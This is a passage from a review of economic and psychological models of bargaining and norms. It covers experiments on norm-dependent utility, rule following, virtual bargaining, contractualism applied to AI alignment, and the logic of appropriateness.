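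These ratings are made up, and a modeller who chose them after seeing the prices could explain anything. Krupka and Weber avoid this by measuring N separately from behaviour. They describe a situation to people who never play it and ask them to rate every possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then pick one action at random and pay the raters whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session. This gives raters a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate instead of their own opinion. Raters could match on many different patterns of answers, so they need a focal point, and a norm they all recognise can serve as one.

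They tried this on two versions of the dictator game. In the first, the dictator has $10 and can give some of it away. In the second, each player has $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven divisions, but raters judged taking more harshly. An $8 to $2 division scored −0.44 when the dictator gave $2 and −0.67 when the dictator took $3.

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students act as dictators in one of the two versions, for real money. They estimated that players would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. The two are two points apart, so w is about $2.83. With the average ratings, the two most common temptations are worth:

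| Version | Keep all $10 | Split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | 10 − 2.83 × 0.80 = $7.74 | 5 + 2.83 × 0.87 = $7.46 |
| Taking | 10 − 2.83 × 0.90 = $7.45 | 5 + 2.83 × 0.93 = $7.63 |

The better choice switches from keeping everything in the giving version to splitting equally in the taking version, although the money is the same. Real choices vary around these averages, so the model predicts a shift in proportions. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. Because even taking a little was rated inappropriate, the ratings also implied that dictators who took something would more often take everything. Among those who left the other player less than half, the share who left nothing rose from 40% to 52%.

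Almost all raters rated the equal split very appropriate, but only a minority of dictators chose it, so the raters were probably not just reporting what they expected people to do.

### The option to take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment in which both players received $5 and the dictator received another $5 to share or keep. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. That share fell to 35% when they could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10% when they could take up to $5.

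Fixed preferences about payoffs do not explain this result. Someone who gives money away when she could keep it all dislikes the gap between the payoffs enough to pay to narrow it. Adding an option to widen the gap should not tempt her to take it, and it gives her no reason to stop giving. Galeotti and colleagues found a similar effect with contracts, where removing an option that neither side would have picked changed the choice between the others.

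List suggested that the available options affect which norm people think applies. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it shows some restraint when she could also take. His experiment could not confirm this, but Krupka and Weber later collected ratings for his game. Giving nothing scored −0.75 when the dictator could not take and −0.26 when she could take $1, while ratings for giving half or more hardly changed. At the weight they estimated for List's participants, about $1.34 per rating point, the option to take makes giving nothing about 65 cents more attractive in a game over $5.

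List also ran a version in which both players earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Dictators could still take up to $5, but 66% neither gave nor took anything. A rule that people should keep what they have earned would explain this better than a general wish for equal payoffs.

Krupka and Weber's approach also fits an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could leave with the $10 before the game began, without the other person ever learning about it. Sharing fell by about half. Raters scored leaving quietly at −0.07 and keeping the $10 in the standard game at −0.80. Both choices give the same payoffs, so a utility function that depends only on payoffs can't distinguish them.

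### Following a rule for its own sake

These estimates give an average weight on norms, but people may differ in how much they care about them. To measure this, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, had each participant guide a stick figure past five red traffic lights. Participants started with €8 and lost 8 cents a second, so waiting five seconds at all five lights cost €2. The instructions said only that the rule was to wait until each light turned green, and participants could walk on at any time without a penalty.

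Nobody else gained or lost anything, so both selfish people and people who dislike inequality should have ignored the lights. Instead, 62.5% waited at all five. Without the sentence stating the rule, only 12.5% did.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found similar behaviour in experiments with 14,034 people. Between 55% and 70% followed a costly, arbitrary rule when they were anonymous and alone. About 60% did so even when a plain grey waiting area replaced the traffic light, so habits from the road are not the main reason. Many people seem willing to follow rules at some cost, though the experiments do not show how much this affects a negotiation.

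Kimbrough and Vostroknutov looked for that link by having their participants play other games afterwards. In one, groups of four could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. The researchers secretly grouped together the people who had waited longest at the lights. By the last round, those groups were contributing 64% of their money, compared with 29% in groups that had waited less. But in randomly mixed groups, waiting time did not predict how much a person contributed. This suggests that the rule-followers were applying a norm of contributing as long as others do, and were not simply more generous.

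The results for bargaining are weaker. People who waited longer gave slightly more in a dictator game (a correlation of 0.19, p = 0.06). In an ultimatum game over €16, waiting time had almost no correlation with the smallest offer a responder would accept (0.03). That minimum was higher among the tenth of responders who waited longest (€5) than among the tenth who waited least (€2), but each group had only seven people. Waiting time did not reliably predict offers either, which is less surprising, because even someone who doesn't care about norms will offer more to avoid a refusal.

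When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured the norm for responders, raters thought it about equally appropriate to set any minimum up to half the sum. A norm that permits so much gives little guidance to people who want to follow it, which may be why the responders' results were weak.

### An agent that learned from human play

In *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues built a negotiating program that learned such weights from data. It played a game on a board of coloured squares, where players needed tiles of the right colours to reach a goal. They scored 100 points for reaching it, plus 5 for each tile left over. If they fell short, they lost 10 points for each remaining square. One player could propose a single exchange of tiles, which the other could accept or refuse.

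Gal and colleagues assumed that a responder weighs four things: the responder's own gain, the pair's combined gain, the difference in final scores and the difference in what each side gains from the trade. They let u be the weighted sum of these and set the chance of acceptance at

1/(1 + e^(−u)),

which is one half when u is 0 and approaches 1 as u grows. People can thus make mistakes, especially when a decision is close. The program estimated the weights from 192 games between 32 people, and the version they used had two types of responder with different weights. It then proposed the exchange with the highest expected score, allowing for the chance of refusal.

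In the test, ten new people played 21 games, with four kinds of proposer facing the same positions. Responders believed all the proposers were human.

| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Refused | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned social weights | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Humans | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-interested game theory | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

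The self-interested player proposed the exchange that was best for itself without leaving the responder worse off. In one game, the proposer would have had 75 points without a trade and the responder 150. The self-interested player proposed an exchange that would have given it 180 points and the responder 155, and the responder refused. The learning program proposed an exchange that gave them 170 each, and the responder accepted.

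Dislike of unequal final scores may not explain that refusal. The rejected trade would have left the players 25 points apart, compared with 75 without it. With a b of 0.25, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts a refusal only if the responder's a is above 0.95. But the trade would have given the proposer 105 points and the responder 5, so a responder who compares gains would have an obvious reason to refuse.

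The program also learned to ask for favours. In another game, it proposed a trade that lowered the responder's score from 170 points to 150 and raised its own from 45 to 70. It made four such proposals and the responders agreed, although the training data contained only one example.

The ranking is uncertain because there were so few games. Gal and colleagues report that their program did significantly better than the self-interested player and, by a looser standard, than the humans, but they do not report that it did significantly better than the Nash bargaining player. The experiment shows that weights learned from some people can help predict how others will act in new positions on the same board. Gal and colleagues left open whether the weights would work in a different kind of negotiation.

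### Do the weights stay the same?

The main objection to all these models is that people's weights seem to change with their role and the setting. *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, by Bolle and Otto, cites a study by Blanco and co-authors that estimated individuals' dislike of inequality from ultimatum and dictator games. The estimates poorly predicted how the same people played a prisoner's dilemma and a game with a common fund.

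Bolle and Otto propose that people adopt different preferences in strong and weak bargaining positions. They write utility as x + cy, where x is a person's own payoff, y is the other side's, and c is negative for someone who wants the other side to have less. When two people divide a sum and get nothing if they fail to agree, someone whose c is −0.5 refuses anything under a third. A reputation for spite can therefore protect a bargainer, and people may learn how much spite benefits them in each position.

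They applied this to an earlier experiment with alternating offers, in which the weak side would get 4% of the sum if talks failed and the strong side would get 36% or 64%. To fit the results, they needed a c between −0.7 and −1.2 for the weak side and between −0.2 and −0.7 for the strong side, so no single range fitted both. In their own market experiments, a model with two or three roles, each described by two numbers, fitted better than one with several hundred individual weights.

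If they are right, weights estimated from a person's behaviour as a buyer may be wrong when the same person is selling. But Bolle and Otto admit they have no general method for defining roles. A modeller who can invent a new role whenever the old weights fail has the same problem as one who can redescribe the outcomes after seeing the price.

Norm-dependent utility can avoid this problem because w can stay the same while the ratings change, and a researcher can collect the ratings in advance. Krupka and Weber found that one pair of weights on money and norms described three dictator experiments reasonably well, and that people were willing to pay about $5 to act appropriately. Weights from their own experiment also predicted the direction of the changes in the other two.

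The ratings don't seem to depend on the rater's role in the game. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that ratings were stable across dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The ratings can also reveal differences between groups. In Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), *When in Rome*, participants rated tipping and punctuality, and foreign-born students gave different answers when trying to match Americans' answers than when trying to match those of people from their home country. A researcher might use the same method to test whether the bicycle's seller and buyer recognise different norms for friends and strangers.

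However, the weight on norms may not be constant either. Participants in List's $5 game would give up only $2.67 to act appropriately, compared with $5.66 in Krupka and Weber's $10 game. Weights estimated from the larger games predicted too much fairness in the smaller one. Krupka and Weber also expect that much higher stakes would require new weights.

The evidence comes mostly from dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse. Combining measured norms with waiting times helped Kimbrough and Vostroknutov predict choices in the dictator and common-fund games, but the results for ultimatum games were mixed. Measured norms can therefore predict some of the changes that look like shifting preferences, but this is better established for giving than for bargaining. A stronger test would collect ratings of offers and refusals for several roles, estimate the weights in one negotiation, and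 use them unchanged to predict the next.

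## Reasoning from what both sides would agree to

Models with social preferences or measured norms change the goals that the standard model gives a bargainer. A second approach keeps the standard model's goals but changes how people reason from them to a choice.

The Hi-Lo game shows why standard game theory's account of reasoning might need repair. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. Each gets $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses Hi. But under the standard account, each player looks for the best response to what the other will do, and Hi is the best response only to Hi. Both players face this problem, so each has to predict a choice that depends on what the other expects them to choose. Caring about the other player's earnings doesn't help, because a generous player has to make the same prediction.

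Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) propose in *Unwritten rules* that people escape this circle by virtual bargaining, which means choosing what both parties would agree to if they could negotiate openly. The Hi-Lo players would agree on Hi, and both can see this, so they don't need to talk.

Hi-Lo alone is weak evidence for the theory. A player who assumes the other player chooses at random should also pick Hi, since it earns $5 on average and Lo earns 50 cents.

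### "What should we do?"

Team reasoning is an older answer to the same puzzle, associated with the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and does her part. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes people as sometimes aiming for the highest collective payoff and also reasoning towards it in a distinctive way.

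Both theories recommend Hi, but they can disagree when interests conflict. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) gives an example in which two players earn 10 and 1 if both choose A, 5 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A team that wants the largest total picks A, because 11 is more than 10. Virtual bargainers pick B, because the second player would never agree to 1 when 5 was available.

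A team could aim for something other than the largest total, and Misyak and colleagues suggest that virtual bargaining may explain where a team's aims come from. Virtual bargaining also applies to people who are not a team. Suppose a lazy despot and a servant have to carry a table, and both are standing near the same end. They both know how a negotiation would turn out, so the servant walks to the far end without being told.

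*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes an experiment in which the rule for marking boxes changes while the players' goals stay the same. Each of three boxes hides either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. The sender knows what is in each box and can put one token on one box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. When both know there is only one banana, the obvious rule is to mark it. When both know there are two bananas and a scorpion, senders usually mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. Players had a new partner every round, so no pair could build up its own code.

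Senders reversed the signal much less often when the receiver did not know that there were two bananas. When the receiver could open only one box, senders usually went back to marking a banana. Both players wanted points throughout, so the rule changed because of what they knew and could do. But their interests never conflicted, which makes this game easier than bargaining over a price.

### Agreements that neither side can exploit

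Nobody enforces an imagined agreement, so each party has to consider whether the other would keep to it. The formal theory first excludes agreements that a party could exploit. In Misyak and colleagues' version, an agreement is feasible unless one player's most profitable way of breaking it would hurt the other.

The players then choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of utility gains, as in the Nash solution. They measure these gains against a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of moves where neither player could do better by changing only their own move. Every Nash equilibrium is feasible because nobody can gain by leaving it. An agreement can also be feasible if a player could gain by breaking it, as long as doing so would harm nobody.

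In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to cooperate is not feasible because each player earns most by defecting, which hurts the other. Two team reasoners who want the best result for the pair would cooperate, but virtual bargainers defect. Misyak and Chater accept that their theory does not directly explain why so many people cooperate in such one-off games.

### The Boobytrap game

They designed a game in which their theory and standard game theory make different predictions. It is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, to cooperate and also give up 1 point to set a trap. If the other player defects, they lose 100 points. Otherwise, the trap does nothing. The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

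| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 sets a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| Player 1 defects | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
| Player 1 sets a trap | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Setting a trap earns a player 1 point less than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player who looks for the best response therefore never sets one. Without traps, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so standard theory predicts that both players defect and get 20 points.

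Virtual bargainers can do better. If both agree to set traps, each gets 29. A player's most profitable way of breaking this agreement is to cooperate without a trap, which saves a point and costs the other player nothing, so the agreement is feasible. (Misyak and Chater's original wording excluded any gain at the other's expense. Read literally, it would rule this agreement out, because a player could cooperate 199 times in 200 and defect once, gaining about a third of a point on average at a small cost to the other.)

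The players can save most of the cost by setting traps only some of the time. If a player sets a trap with probability q and otherwise cooperates, someone who defects against them gets

40(1 − q) − 100q = 40 − 140q

on average, compared with 30 for cooperating. Defecting stops paying once q is above 1/14, or about 7%. The best virtual bargain is for both players to set traps just over 7% of the time, for an average of about 29.9 each.

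Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played for money. They first played 80 games with a reduced set of options, then ten with all three options. They had a new anonymous partner each time and saw the result after every game.

| Player's own options | Other player's options | Cooperated | Defected | Set a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, trap | Cooperate, trap | 99.7% | – | 0.3% |
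| Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, defect | 7.5% | 92.5% | – |
| Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, trap | 86.1% | 13.9% | – |
| Cooperate, trap | Cooperate, defect | 67.5% | – | 32.5% |
| All three | All three | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

Standard theory fits the first two rows but not the other three, where it predicts that nobody sets a trap and everyone who can defect does. The students set traps when there was a defector to deter and almost never otherwise. In the full game, no pair ended up with both players defecting. The students set traps about three times as often as the best virtual bargain requires, although each extra trap lost them only a point.

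Learning could explain some of this. The same 18 people kept meeting, and anyone who lost 100 points to a trap had a good reason to stop defecting. When the other player could set a trap, defection fell from 23% in the first half of the reduced games to 7% in the second. But defection was already below 25% the first time the students saw those games.

Players who set traps may also have enjoyed punishing defectors, which would be a social preference and not a new way of reasoning. Misyak and Chater suggest a test in which a coin decides whether the other player cooperates or defects. If people care only about who ends up with what, they should set as many traps as they do when a person chooses. Virtual bargainers should set fewer, because nobody can make an agreement with a coin. However, people who want to punish deliberate defection would also set fewer, just as Blount's responders accepted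 smaller offers from a chance device than from a person.

Random mistakes could also produce some traps. If people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more points, they should always set traps less often than they cooperate. A weaker trap would test this explanation. If the trap left a defector with 25 points instead of −100, defecting would earn 40 − 15q points on average, so traps would deter it only when q was above two thirds. Virtual bargainers should then set traps more often than they simply cooperate. Misyak and Chater proposed both tests but left them for later work.

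They also apply the theory to an ultimatum game in which the responder commits to a minimum in advance. If the two players are in symmetrical positions, the best bargain is an even split, which is the most common result in many experiments. But the feasibility condition requires the responder to insist on half, because with a lower minimum the proposer could offer less and gain at the responder's expense. Blount's responders demanded well under half on average, so the theory fits what proposers offer better than what responders demand.

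### Breaking a rule because the owner would agree

Virtual bargaining may also explain why people think some rules have exceptions. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 360 people about a man named Hank, who is offered money by a stranger to do something to his neighbour's property. The requests ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the offers from $100 to $1 million. In one version, the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. Another 100 people estimated how much money someone would want before agreeing to each kind of damage.

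People who follow a strict rule against touching other people's property should ignore the size of the offer, while those who imagine a negotiation should accept more damage when Hank has more money to share. On average, the answers followed the second pattern: approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation an owner would want. But about 60% of participants rejected every request they saw, so the pattern came from a minority.

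Participants also said how much Hank would owe his neighbour if he accepted. Many chose half the money. Other answers tended to follow the compensation that owners would want, when the offer was large enough to cover it. A negotiation could plausibly produce either answer, but people might instead have reached them by combining a wish to do the most good with concern for the neighbour.

A second experiment separated these explanations. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he couldn't contact. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by mistake. Someone who wanted to do the most good would give the money to charity, and someone who cared equally about the two owners would treat them alike. Of 163 participants, 42% said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, 42% said he should refuse, about 10% would have paid both owners, 2% chose charity,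 and nobody wanted to pay only Carol. Most of those who wanted Hank to accept therefore thought he owed money to the person whose agreement he needed.

In two further experiments with 727 people in total, the neighbour was either reasonable and likely to agree, or unreasonable and likely to refuse even if he would be better off. More people told Hank to paint the house and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable, so they were thinking about this particular neighbour, not only about what a typical owner would accept.

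People could reach the same judgments by following a simpler rule that lets them use someone's property if the owner would consent and they pay a fair price. Hank would need to predict his neighbour's answer, but not imagine offers and counter-offers. The scenarios also measure what people approve of when someone else acts, which may differ from what they would do if they stood to gain $1 million themselves.

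### Adding gains or multiplying them

If people do imagine an agreement, we still need to know which one they consider best. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared multiplying everyone's gains (the Nash product) with adding them up. In one scenario, three equally large groups could save different amounts on a medical visit. One proposal would save them $1, $101 and $101, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201).

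Participants picked the best compromise from three proposals. Some saw only numbers, and others also saw charts. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of the choices made from numbers alone were for the largest product and 17% were for the largest sum. With charts, the share choosing the largest product rose to between 67% and 76%, depending on the chart. The 76% came from the chart that displayed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have led more people to choose the largest sum.

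Participants may simply have liked equality, since the $51 proposal is also the most equal. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with a formula that adds the gains and subtracts a penalty for inequality. They tried penalties of every strength, and whenever the two methods disagreed, people preferred the product. At two strengths the methods never disagreed, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

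These participants were judging a compromise between other people, much as an arbitrator would. People bargaining for themselves don't always act the same way. In the ticket game, many pairs who knew both prizes departed from the Nash solution, and a virtual bargain that follows the Nash product would also fail to predict this.

### Rules as cheap stand-ins for bargaining

Imagining a negotiation before every choice would take so much effort that people would seldom get anything done. Misyak and colleagues suggest that earlier bargains serve as precedents. If a singer and a support band split the money evenly at their last concert, both will expect to do the same at the next.

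*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general theory of moral judgment. Contractualism is the view that what is right depends on what the people affected would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and computing power. On this theory, a rule is a stored approximation of an agreement, so people don't have to work the agreement out again.

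Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should work this way too. A system would have several methods available. It could follow a rule, simulate a negotiation, or ask the people concerned to negotiate, which matters most when a new situation affects several parties and they need a firm agreement. It would choose the method with the highest expected value of

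product of everyone's utility gains − cost of the method.

Suppose two people who often trade with each other use the rule "same price as last time". Usually each gains $50, so the product of their gains is 2,500. In an unusual deal, the old price would give one of them $90 and the other $10, for a product of 900, while a simulated negotiation would get them back to $50 each. If one deal in 20 is unusual, following the rule lowers the product by 1,600/20 = 80 on average, so simulating a negotiation is worthwhile only if the effort lowers the product by less than 80. If a deal looks odd and the chance that it is unusual rises to a half, that limit rises to 800.

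The formula's result depends on the units used to measure each person's gains. If we measure one person's gains in cents instead of dollars, every product becomes 100 times as large but the cost of thinking stays the same, so a simulation that was worth up to 80 is now worth up to 8,000. The Nash solution doesn't depend on units, but subtracting a cost removes that advantage, so the formula needs a further assumption about how to compare utilities with costs.

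It is also hard to know when to stop following a rule. Checking whether the rule gives a bad result means working out what people would have agreed to, which is the effort the rule was supposed to save. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may do this only when a situation seems unusual. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos doubts that computing capacity alone decides which method people use. Kardos notes that people prefer some kinds of judgment to others, and that judgments made without a model of the situation tend to persist.

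### What the theory still needs

Chater acknowledges several difficulties. To simulate a negotiation, people or machines need an account of how negotiations go, and game theory provides only a thin one. Status, reputation and precedent affect real bargains. Even a simple sale is hard to analyse when neither side knows the other's limit, as with the strangers and the bicycle. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in such cases, under standard assumptions, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both sides would gain from one, unless it receives an outside subsidy. Chater expects that explaining how people reach agreements will be no easier than explaining human intelligence as a whole.

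The parties also have to imagine the same bargain. If the bicycle's seller thinks she and her friend would agree on $120 and the friend thinks it would be $150, they still have to talk. Mandel's buyers and sellers named different prices for deals between friends, and Babcock and Loewenstein's plaintiffs and defendants expected different awards. People can also imagine whatever agreement suits them. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who decides that his neighbour would welcome bleach on the lawn because he never liked it anyway.

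Finally, each party must reason only from common knowledge. Suppose the servant has noticed wet paint on the despot's end of the table. If both knew about it, they would swap ends, but the servant can't count on that until he mentions the paint. A clever inference that only one party makes can cause the same problem. Chater notes that people can take a lot of shared knowledge for granted because they have similar minds and upbringings, whereas designers would have to build or train the same ways of thinking into an AI system.

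The theory also needs utilities to select an agreement. Moore and colleagues gave their participants exact numbers, but acknowledge that these aren't available in most real cases. Levine and colleagues had to estimate a price for Hank's neighbour by surveying other people, and someone with a sacred value may not have a price.

Virtual bargaining requires utilities, which limits what it can explain about social conditions. Misyak and colleagues represent friendship by changing the payoffs to include concern for the other person, so the friend's discount on the bicycle still comes from a different goal. Their formal version also leaves out what the options are called, although they hope to extend it, so it can't yet explain why a name such as "Community Game" might increase cooperation.

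*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) treats virtual bargaining as an exchange of reasons instead of multiplying utilities. Each reason is that an action promotes or violates one of a person's values. The reasons can't be added up, so many weak objections do not outweigh a strong one. This would suit modelling someone who refuses to put a price on a family grave. But a modeller still has to know how strongly each action affects each person's values and which reasons outweigh which. So far, the only support for the framework is a worked example from a household.

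## Acting on what is appropriate

In all the models so far, bargainers choose the option that scores highest, whether the score counts money, fairness, approval or the product of both sides' gains. A more radical proposal has no score, so the bicycle's seller asks her friend for $120 because that is what people do when they sell to a friend, and she never compares how good each price would be for her.

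The idea comes from political science. *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) describes a common view of action, the logic of anticipated consequences and prior preferences, in which people predict what each option would lead to and pick the one they like best. *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen and March, 2004) sets out an alternative in which people follow their institutions' rules of proper behaviour. They ask, in effect, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An action is appropriate if it fits what others expect of a person in that role and situation.

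Elster (2012), in *Social Norms*, similarly distinguishes rational action, which has the form "if you want to achieve Y, do X", from social norms. The simplest norms have the form "do X" or "don't do X", without any goal, and others add a condition, such as "if others do Y, then do X". A bargainer might never haggle with friends, or might lower her price whenever the other side raises its offer, and neither rule requires her to work out what she would gain.

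If people followed norms this strictly, the size of the gain would not matter. That was true of the majority who rejected every request in the survey about Hank and his neighbour, but not of the others. Krupka and Weber's dictators also seemed willing to trade appropriateness against money. Elster's description therefore fits some people better than others.

Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that the two logics overlap considerably and that it is unclear whether they are theories, perspectives or deliberately simplified types. A seller who gives a friend a discount to keep the friendship is thinking about consequences and also doing what friends do. To tell the two logics apart, we need an account of how a person gets from the situation to the action.

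### People as pattern completers

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's brain contains something that works like a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In their theory, people absorb a culture as they grow up, much as a language model absorbs its training text, and then act by predicting what someone like them would do. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. They compare a person, Alice, to an actor playing the role of Alice, who predicts what Alice would do and then does it.

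A decision starts with an observation, o, such as "a friend asks what she wants for her bicycle". The person then adds further pieces of text, z₁, z₂ and so on. Each is either a memory that resembles what she is already considering or the network's answer to a question. Finally, the network predicts an action, a:

a ~ p(· | o, z₁, z₂, …, z_K)

Here p gives the probability of each possible continuation, and ~ means the network draws one with those probabilities. The person stores the whole sequence in memory, so this sale can affect her next one.

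Leibo and colleagues call the series of questions a decision logic. The utility maximiser's logic asks what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. March and Olsen's logic asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person I am, and what such a person does in such a situation. In the case of the bicycle, it might go like this:

| Step | With a stranger | With a friend |
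|---|---|---|
| Observation | Someone who saw the advertisement asks for the price | A friend asks for the price |
| Memory | Buyers usually offer less than the asking price | This friend helped her move house |
| What kind of situation is this? | A sale in which people haggle | A sale that is partly a favour |
| What kind of person am I? | A seller who won't let a buyer cheat her | A friend who returns favours |
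| What does such a person do? | Asks for $180 | Asks for $120 |

Changing the text can change the price. If the seller also remembers that this friend made a profit reselling the last thing she sold him, $180 becomes more likely. It also becomes more likely if she has in mind the goal of raising as much money as possible, because her culture has taught her how people with that goal behave. Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives and pursue goals. In their theory, a goal is one more piece of text that makes some continuations more likely than others.

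The distinction between rules and goals therefore matters less than in the standard model. A friend's arrival can bring to mind the rule "Friends don't haggle" and the goal "I want him to be pleased", and both affect the price in the same way. A modeller can still study them separately by adding or removing one at a time.

The theory also treats utility maximisation as something people learn to do where others expect it. A manager may face criticism at work for making a decision without a defensible cost-benefit analysis, but might also face criticism for producing one when selling a bicycle to a friend.

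### Norms people can state and norms they cannot

Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. Behaviour is normative when a large group of people, mostly strangers, share a conventional pattern of sanctions that encourages it.

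A sanction can work without anyone losing anything. Someone who overhears "he charged his own friend full price!" learns what other people disapprove of, and will be less likely to do the same. This is harder to explain with a model in which people respond only to their own rewards and punishments.

Explicit norms are those people can put into words, such as "fixed prices, no haggling". A person stores a new explicit norm as a memory, and it affects her behaviour only when she recalls it. Implicit norms are those people follow without being able to state them precisely, such as how low a first offer can go before it becomes insulting. Implicit norms are part of the network itself. Repetition can make an explicit norm implicit, which would explain why experienced hagglers seldom have to think about what to say.

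According to the theory, implicit norms usually override explicit ones when they conflict, and implicit norms change through practice rather than argument. A seller who moves to a country where everyone haggles may read that she should refuse the first offer and agree with the advice, but still accept the first offer she gets. She would be most likely to do this when tired or distracted, since recalling an explicit rule takes attention.

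The theory is mainly about norms between strangers, so it covers only part of what happens between the friends. An earlier and longer version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), treats friends and family separately. What is appropriate between friends, such as taking turns paying for dinner, depends on their history, and one of them can change it alone, whereas changing a norm among strangers takes many people.

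### Where preferences come from

The standard model starts with preferences and derives choices from them. In Leibo and colleagues' account, pattern completion produces the preferences themselves. A seller who remembers giving several friends a good price may conclude that she is the kind of person who looks after her friends, which will then influence her next sale. Another seller, who was just like her at first but happened to need money when the first friend asked, may come to see herself as someone who keeps business and friendship apart.

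An experimenter could test this by randomly requiring some sellers to give a discount in their first sale and others to charge full price. If the theory is right, the first group should later be more generous to other friends when everyone is free to choose. If preferences are fixed, the first sale should make no difference, as long as the sellers learn nothing from it about what buyers will accept.

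Economists often infer a person's utilities from past choices. Leibo and colleagues object that this method assumes the utilities stay the same, so it fails when someone switches from rock to electronic music. An economist could reply that the person's utility for each kind of music depends on what they have already heard, and could answer almost any other example in a similar way.

### Is everything utility maximisation?

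The general defence starts from the premise that consistent choices always maximise something. Suppose a person picks one option from every menu we can make out of a finite set, and removing options she did not pick never changes her choice. (The Nash solution has the same property.) We can then construct her utilities by giving the highest number to the option she picks from the full set, the next highest to the one she picks from what remains, and so on. She will pick the option with the highest number from any menu, because she already picked it from a set that included everything on that menu.

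A seller who decides only by asking herself what people like her do still counts as a utility maximiser if her answers are consistent. This is a theorem, and it holds however she reaches her decisions.

The second premise is that we can include the context in the description of an outcome, as Broome does, so that $120 from a friend is a different outcome from $120 from a stranger. Together, the premises seem to let the theory account for any choice, because whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, we can describe the outcomes in more detail until the inconsistency disappears.

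An example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) shows the drawback of this. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her behaviour is sensible, but no fixed ranking of "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple" fits both choices, because she prefers "nothing" to "this apple" when it is the last one and prefers "this apple" to "nothing" when there is another.

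A defender of utility can treat taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of two. The guest then prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. This is a reasonable description of her, and it predicts that she will also leave the last apple tomorrow.

The trouble comes if there is no limit on such descriptions. Suppose the options are nothing, a red apple and a green apple, and the guest is never indifferent. There are three menus with two options and one with all three, so she could choose in

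2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24

different ways. Only six of these fit a fixed utility function, one for each ranking of the three options. But suppose we describe each outcome by everything else that was on the menu, as in "the red apple, when the green one and nothing were also available". Each outcome then appears on only one menu. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever she picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, and all 24 patterns will maximise utility. The theory now fits the guest, but it would have fitted her just as well if she had chosen by rolling dice.

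Sen concludes that we cannot tell from the choices alone whether they are consistent. We also need something from outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

### Limits on redescribing outcomes

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to add a norm to a theory of choice while keeping it falsifiable. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For example, "Don't take the last apple" forbids taking an apple, whether red or green, when the only alternative is taking nothing. The person then chooses the best permitted option according to a ranking that stays the same across menus.

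Under this norm, the guest must take nothing whenever there is only one apple. Her ranking determines only what she takes from the two menus with both apples, so the six rankings produce only four patterns, including the polite guest's. The theory now excludes 20 of the 24 patterns, compared with 18 for ordinary utilities, and it fits her choices better.

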